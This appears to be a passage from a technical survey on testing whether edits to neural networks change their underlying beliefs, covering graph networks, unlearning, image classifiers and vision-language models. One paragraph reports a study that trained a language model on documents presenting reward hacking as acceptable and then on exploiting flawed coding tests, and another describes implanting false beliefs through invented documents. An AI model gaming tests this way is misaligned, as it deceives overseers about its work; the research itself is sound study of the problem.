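The interventions on probabilistic beliefs were done in language models. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers inserted a new belief into a model's activations and checked whether its recommendation changed when the belief implied that it should. The recommendations followed the inserted beliefs, while a random vector barely changed them. A probe could still read the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer changed the recommendation. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses the geometry of beliefs in Llama 3.2, a transformer, to design interventions.

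For recurrent networks, the nearest equivalent is the edit to the Sokoban agent, which changed a plan rather than a probability. The example with the two doors suggests a stricter test. After the second smell, researchers could shift the activations so that the probe reads 0.20 instead of 0.85, and then give the network a third smell. If the network updates the edited belief by Bayes' rule, the next reading should be 0.48, compared with 0.90 without the edit. A reading of 0.90 despite the edit would suggest that the network also keeps the information elsewhere.

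Designers could also build an explicit belief into the network. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the network's opaque state with two explicit parts, an estimate and its uncertainty, which the agent uses to choose its actions. Someone editing the belief would then know where to look, although labelling a value "uncertainty" does not guarantee that training will make it measure uncertainty.

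### Correcting one node in a graph

Graph networks classify linked items, or nodes, such as borrowers in a financial network. In a typical design, each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours and then multiplies the result by weights shared by all nodes. The input for one node therefore contains part of the input for others.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications*, found that this makes the networks very hard to edit. They trained the network on a single misclassified node until it gave the right label, then measured accuracy on the test nodes. They describe the resulting damage as the edit spreading through the graph.

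A chain of four nodes, A–B–C–D, shows how this happens. Suppose the nodes share no features and we fine-tune a single linear layer on A. Every other node's output then changes in proportion to how much its input overlaps with A's, as in the naive edit of a layer's memory.

| Node | Change without averaging | Change after one round of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A (edited) | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 67% |
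| C | 0% | 33% |
| D | 0% | 0% |

After averaging, A's input is half A and half B, while B's is a third each of A, B and C, so the two inputs overlap. C also changes, although it has no link to A, because its input and A's both contain B. A second round of averaging would extend the change to D. The edit affects other nodes because they all share the edited weights and averaging has made their inputs more alike, so nothing has to travel along the links after the edit.

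Liu and colleagues' remedy, EGNN, adds a small ordinary network to the trained graph network. The small network receives only a node's own features, and its output is added to that of the graph network:

output for node v = h_v + g(x_v)

Here h_v is the graph network's output and g(x_v) is the small network's. The researchers first train g briefly, with a penalty for changing the existing predictions. To make an edit, they freeze the graph network and train g until the chosen node gets the right label.

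The next table shows how many percentage points test accuracy fell after one correction, averaged over 50 separate edits. GCN is a standard graph network, and the ordinary network doesn't use the links.

| Graph | Ordinary network | GCN | GCN with EGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Flickr | 10.1 | 37.3 | 6.3 |
| Reddit | 2.5 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 7.5 | 46.5 | 2.7 |

The links carry useful information, so ignoring them entirely would not be a good solution. On Reddit, the GCN was 95.5 per cent accurate before editing, compared with 72.4 per cent for the ordinary network. But after a single plain edit on ogbn-arxiv, the GCN's accuracy was 23.7 per cent, well below the edited ordinary network's 45.2 per cent. On Cora, both networks lost similar amounts of accuracy, so averaging does not always do this much harm.

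EGNN corrected the chosen node in at least 94 per cent of cases in every setting, and in most settings it corrected the node every time. With GraphSAGE, another graph network, a single EGNN edit on ogbn-arxiv lowered accuracy by 0.64 points, but a series of edits lowered it by up to 20.

The corrections also carried over to other nodes. Liu and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of one class's training nodes, trained a network with those labels, and then corrected one of the mislabelled nodes. Accuracy on the whole class rose considerably, though part of the gain could come from the network becoming more likely to predict that class for nodes in general.

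EGNN adds a correction to the graph network's output and leaves the network's own representation of the node unchanged. It therefore changes the prediction for the node without locating or rewriting the association that caused the error.

Locality is also harder to define in a graph. In *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training* (2024), the goal is still to leave unrelated inputs alone, but two nodes can be related by similar features or by a link. If a lender discovers that one borrower is a fraud, borrowers with close ties to that person may be worth rechecking, even if they have little else in common. EGNN's correction reaches borrowers with similar features anywhere in the graph, but it cannot spread along links.

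## Testing an edit when the output is not text

When EGNN corrects a node, the only visible result is a changed label, as with most edits to classifiers. A tester can check an edit to a language model in far more ways, such as rephrasing the question, asking what follows from the answer, and looking for contradictions between answers.

### What text makes possible

Hase and colleagues measured all three in small language models of about 100 million weights. Before any editing, the models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question in 69.5 per cent of pairs from one dataset and 25.8 per cent from another. When they were right about a fact, such as that vipers are vertebrates, they were also right about what follows from it 85.6 per cent of the time. A model that labels "vipers have brains" as false should also label "vipers are vertebrates" as false, but the models made this kind of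 reverse inference in only 16.5 per cent of cases.

Such scores are most useful for comparing a model before and after an edit. On questions that the researchers corrected, agreement between answers to different wordings rose from 61.4 to 94.5 per cent, so an edit can leave a model more consistent about a fact than its training did. Edits did the most damage to closely related facts. On one dataset, an edit preserved 63.5 per cent of randomly chosen other answers, compared with 47.9 per cent of answers about the same person, such as where a prizewinner had studied.

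Slocum and colleagues set a higher standard with three requirements, the first two of which are generality and robustness. Generality means that a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text that repeated the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. No single test was enough. One model, for example, used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text.

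The third requirement is that a probe trained on activations from ordinary true and false statements should classify the implanted claim as true. In a stricter version, the researchers searched for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, and found one for all but the most plausible falsehoods. They add that this difference can come from side effects of training, such as unusual vocabulary in the invented documents, rather than from disbelief.

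Later researchers have continued to use these tests. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a training method that makes models accept claims from their instructions more readily, but the beliefs still did not last when another speaker disputed them.

Even a model that passes may not hold the belief deeply. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test) as acceptable. The model then expressed this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates. After further training to exploit flawed coding tests, it behaved worse on unrelated tests than models that had never seen the documents. A deeply held belief should have kept this training from teaching the model that it was badly behaved in general. Documents that created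 a new association, instead of overriding an old one, did steer later learning as intended. Researchers could also test a classifier's beliefs by what it learns next, since this method does not depend on conversation.

### A closed list of labels

In their snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues used one altered photograph of a police van to make VGG16 process a snowy road as a road. If the network treats snowy roads as roads, it should also treat the ground there as somewhere to drive and not as a ski slope or a frozen lake. VGG16's output cannot show any of this, because the network has no "road" class.

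To get labels that the original network doesn't output, researchers could attach a second classification head to the output of the edited layer and train it to name the ground in a picture as road, field, ski slope or frozen lake. The training pictures should leave out snowy roads, so that the head has to classify snowy roads by their resemblance to other ground. Researchers could also look for contradictions between the two heads, such as a photograph that one labels "racing car" and the other "frozen lake".

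Researchers can train a new head before the edit and then freeze it to test whether anything besides the original head can use the change. If they train it after the edit instead, it learns to use whatever the features still contain, so it shows which information survived.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, shows that testing with only the original head can miss much of what a network retains. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that were meant to have forgotten a class of images. After one method, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled none of the forgotten class correctly, but a new linear head on the same features recognised 92.5 per cent of it, compared with 94.0 per cent before the unlearning. Changing only the head, an edit that agents also make, produced similar results at the output.

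However, a high score from a new head does not prove that a network has retained the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues trained a network from scratch without that class, and a new head on its features still recognised 77.4 per cent of the class. On CIFAR-100, this network scored higher (85.2 per cent) than the original (75.0). Features learned from other classes are often good enough to recognise a new one, so the test needs a baseline network that never learned the association.

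Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two classifiers can give identical outputs on every image in a dataset while their features differ. This happens, for example, when the features differ only along a direction that the classification head ignores. Because training runs vary, they compare an unlearned network's features with those of ten networks retrained without the forgotten class. Judged by its predicted labels, a network treated with one unlearning method had forgotten the class perfectly, but its features for that class were less similar to the retrained networks' features than the original network's were. The similarity scores were 0.52 for the unlearned network, 0.58 for the original and 0.80 for another retrained network.

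For the snowy road, the equivalent reference would be several networks trained from scratch on data with plenty of correctly labelled vehicles in snow. This comes close to Slocum and colleagues' third requirement, which compares implanted knowledge with knowledge a model acquired normally. Training these networks is expensive, but only the developers of an editing method would need to do it, not everyone who uses one.

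### No agreed paraphrase for a picture

People mostly agree on whether two questions mean the same thing, but they have no shared standard for whether two photographs of a fire truck on a snowy road show the same case. The second photograph might show the truck from behind, at dusk or half buried, so the tester has to decide which of these variations count.

One common solution is to generate "equivalent" images with a diffusion model. In *ComprehendEdit*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2024) object that the content of generated images can shift unpredictably, and that the usual locality tests use only distant, unrelated images. They instead use real images from the same dataset as the edited one. Images the network got wrong before the edit show whether the correction carries over, and images it got right show what the edit damaged. To save time, they test only the images most and least similar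 to the edited one. The tester still has to choose a dataset and a similarity measure, but these choices are explicit and apply equally to every editing method.

Another option is to alter one photograph in ways that have a known effect on the correct answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses the rule that the answer to a question about a visual illusion should flip when a change to the image reverses the fact in question, and otherwise stay the same. In the fire truck photograph, the ground head should stop outputting "road" if the snow under the truck is replaced with deep water, but its answer should not change if snow is added to the roofs behind the truck.

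A change to an image can also affect the output just by being large. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied networks that answer questions about images. They used pictures that contradict the networks' learned associations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They altered the unexpected object and, as a control, an area of the same size elsewhere. Altering the control area barely affected the preference for one answer over the other. A test of the snow edit needs the same control, with an equal area of snow placed off the road.

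They also found that networks can fail to detect an alteration. Three of their networks shrink every image to a fixed size, which removed most of the blur and noise added to the full-size picture. VGG16 normally receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, so two kinds of snow that differ only in fine grain may be identical at that size. If they are, success on the second kind would not show that the edit generalizes.

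Clean photographs are also too easy a test of locality. Brown and colleagues found that every editing method they tried made classifiers less robust to corruptions such as blur and bad weather. Tests of an edit for winter driving should therefore include photographs taken in fog or through a dirty lens.

### One example fits many rules

A sentence such as "The Space Needle is in Paris" states what should change, but the altered picture of a police van is only an example of the change and fits several rules. The network could learn that a snowy road is a road, that all snow is road, that any pale, smooth ground is road, or that scenes like this one contain police vans.

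Adding exemplars eliminates some of these rules, but the tester still has to write down the intended rule before looking at the results, then choose pictures for which the candidate rules give different answers. A fire truck on a snowy road separates the last rule from the others. A ski slope shows whether all snow now counts as road, and a white beach shows whether all pale ground does. Without a rule fixed in advance, a tester could describe a damaged ski scene either as an unwanted side effect or as evidence that the edit generalises well.

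### A right label from a shifted threshold

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so any change that raises the correct class's score enough will correct the label. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning corrected some of CLIP's "iPod" errors by adjusting how readily the network chose certain classes. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own tests, where they count a belief as updated when the output changes, regardless of the underlying probabilities.

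Suppose VGG16 labels a fire truck on a snowy road "snowplough". The table shows the "fire truck" score minus the "snowplough" score for three photographs. One edit adds 3 to the "fire truck" score for every image, and the other changes only how the network processes snow.

| Photograph | Before | 3 added to every score | Snow processed differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire truck, snowy road | −2 | +1 | +1 |
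| Fire truck, clear road | +4 | +7 | +4 |
| Snowplough, clear road | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Both edits correct the first photograph, but the first edit also makes the network label the snowplough a fire truck. A tester can tell the edits apart by subtracting the average change in the lead on clear roads from the average change on snowy roads. The result is 0 for the shifted threshold and 3 for the edit to snow. The tester needs the network's scores and matching photographs with and without snow.

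The subtraction does not catch every shortcut. If the network has learned to favour "fire truck" whenever it detects snow, the difference will also be large, so the test set needs pictures of snowploughs and several other kinds of vehicle in snow.

### Measures that need checking themselves

Researchers often evaluate image generators and agents with a proxy score, which may not reflect what they want to know. For generators, the score usually comes from CLIP. Many generators also use CLIP's text encoder to process captions, so CLIP may make the same mistakes they do.

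Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, show how to work with an imperfect measure. They wanted to know how often networks that answer questions about images make an error even though their activations contain the right information. Their probe for that information makes mistakes, so they also ran it on altered images, with the relevant object either highlighted or obscured. The true share then lies between two bounds:

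lower bound = 1 − (share with nothing detected) / (share with nothing detected when obscured)

upper bound = (share detected) / (share detected when highlighted)

The bounds hold if the altered images do not make the probe look more reliable than it is. In one network, the probe found the right information in 84.4 per cent of errors, and the lower bound was 77.5 per cent.

The same calculation works for a generator if people label some of its pictures. Suppose CLIP classifies 80 per cent of an edited generator's pictures as blue roses. If it classifies as blue at least 95 per cent of the roses that people call blue, and at most 10 per cent of those they call red, the true share of blue roses is between 78 and 84 per cent. An edit that scores two points higher than another on CLIP may therefore be no better.

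The maze agent's path scores have a different weakness, because they cover only one direct route. Running the agent many times and counting how often it reaches the square addresses this. An agent has even fewer possible moves than a classifier has labels, but each new starting square gives another test of the edit, as a new question would.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested whether their measure, the difference between the scores of two possible answers, predicted which answer a network chose. It did so almost perfectly in eight of nine networks, and less well in the ninth, which splits text into tokens differently. They also let three networks answer freely, and the free answers matched the choices about nine times in ten.

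### The complete test for the snowy road

For the snow edit, a full test would combine five kinds of evidence:

- photographs of vehicles other than police vans on snowy roads
- the same vehicles on slush, packed snow and fresh snow that look different at the network's own resolution
- ski scenes, which should keep their labels
- the ground head, trained before the edit and then frozen
- a probe for snow, trained once on the features before the edit and again on the features after it.

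The next table shows the pattern to expect from each of three outcomes. The first would suggest a changed belief, and the second a changed answer. In the third, the network has lost information instead of learning how to use it.

| Test | Snowy roads count as roads | Only the answer changed | Network no longer registers snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles on snowy roads | corrected | still wrong | corrected |
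| Other kinds of snow | corrected | still wrong | corrected |
| Ski scenes | unchanged | mostly unchanged | often wrong |
| Ground head, snowy road | road | ski slope | road |
| Ground head, ski slope | ski slope | ski slope | road |
| Snow probe after the edit | accurate | accurate | near chance |

Santurkar and colleagues' results on other vehicles rule out the second outcome in its simplest form, but cannot distinguish the first from the third. The third is a real possibility because their method replaces the network's response to a snowy road with its response to a bare one. A perfect edit would remove the difference between the two responses, and VGG16 has no shortcut connection to carry information about snow around the edited layer. But the edit barely reduced accuracy on test photographs that contain snow, so the network probably still detects much of the snow.

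Mixed results would also be informative. If the edit corrects fire trucks and buses but the ground head still outputs "ski slope", the network may have learned only to stop treating snow as evidence against vehicles, and nothing about roads. Such patterns are hard to interpret in small samples, because with only about 20 snowy photographs in a class, each one changes the accuracy for that class by 5 percentage points.

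In the spirit of Jose and Stastny, researchers could also test the edit through further training. They could teach both the edited and unedited networks a new kind of vehicle using only photographs taken on clear roads, then test both in snow. If the edit changed how the network processes snowy roads, the edited network should recognize the new vehicle in snow better than the unedited one.

### Questioning a classifier through CLIP

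Some of these substitutes may be unnecessary for a network that accepts text. CLIP, for example, can compare an image with any caption, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. After editing CLIP's image network, a tester could have CLIP compare a photograph with "a fire truck on a road" and "a fire truck on a ski slope", then repeat the test with both captions reworded.

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) extends this to classifiers that have no language part. It fits a linear map that turns the classifier's features f(x) for an image x into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image:

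CLIP's vector for x ≈ W f(x) + b

A tester can then compare the result with the vector for any caption. Classifiers tested this way could recognise classes from their names alone, sometimes more accurately than CLIP. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to find descriptions of the features behind a classifier's decision.

To test an edit, researchers should fit the map before making the edit and not refit it afterwards. A map fitted afterwards could undo the change. If the edit swapped two directions in the features, the new map would swap them back. The map also inherits CLIP's associations, because it learns to imitate CLIP. If CLIP already places snowy roads close to the word "road", the mapped features may match "road" even when the classifier doesn't use the resemblance.

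When an edit changes how a network matches images with text, the network's vision may not have changed. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that after CLIP-type models unlearned a concept, a linear classifier could still separate images of that concept from others, because the unlearning had mainly disrupted the link between those images and their captions.

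### Questioning a vision-language model

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images, so a tester can reword the question and ask about consequences. Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026) do this in *ReasonEdit* to test corrections that come with reasons. When a model answers wrongly, the user supplies the right answer and the facts that lead to it. The table shows results for 811 errors by the model LLaVA-1.5 on questions that combine a picture with general knowledge. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

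| Test | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ReasonEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected case | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Reworded question | 17 | 76 | 97 |
| Similar image | 52 | 69 | 95 |
| Another image with the facts the model had missed | 45 | 70 | 97 |
| Questions about the reasons themselves | 76 | 39 | 87 |
| Unrelated questions | 100 | 53 | 91 |

Fine-tuning corrected most of the answers, but the model became much worse at questions about the facts that support them. This is a clear sign that fine-tuning changed the answers without changing the belief behind them, and a classifier's labels could not have shown this.

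ReasonEdit leaves the network's weights unchanged. It stores the user's statements, finds those closest to a new question and image, and adds them to the prompt. Its high scores therefore do not show that the network's beliefs changed either. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs implanted by a prompt tend to collapse when challenged, and Qiu and colleagues did not test whether ReasonEdit's edits do.

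The language part can also give the expected answer instead of the one the image supports. When the two conflicted in Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, the eleven open models gave the answer the image supported in only 64 to 82 per cent of cases. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested eleven models with differently worded questions about the same images, and all of them did worse when the wording gave fewer clues to the answer.

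A wrong answer is weak evidence that an edit to the vision part has failed, because the model may not use what that part encodes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Veikherman et al., 2026) found that when a model calls a blue banana yellow, its activations encode the blue almost as strongly as when it answers correctly. The paper estimates that 70 to 84 per cent of errors in the two models studied occur because the model does not use information it has encoded. A probe on the vision part can show whether the edit worked there even if the answer has not changed.

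A right answer can also be misleading. Suppose researchers make the snow edit in the vision part of such a model, and it then answers that a fire truck on a snowy road is on a road. The edit may have made the snow look like road to the model, or it may only have blurred the ground. Vankadaru and DuTell found that models rely more on expectation when an image is less clear. Fire trucks are usually on roads, so if the ground were blurred, the language part would supply the same answer.

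Replacing the photograph with a blank image, as Vankadaru and DuTell did, shows the model's default answer. The tester can then choose a case in which the default and the edit lead to different answers, such as a boat on a trailer on a snowy road. If the model's default answer is that boats are on water, but it answers "road" only after the edit, the default cannot explain the change.
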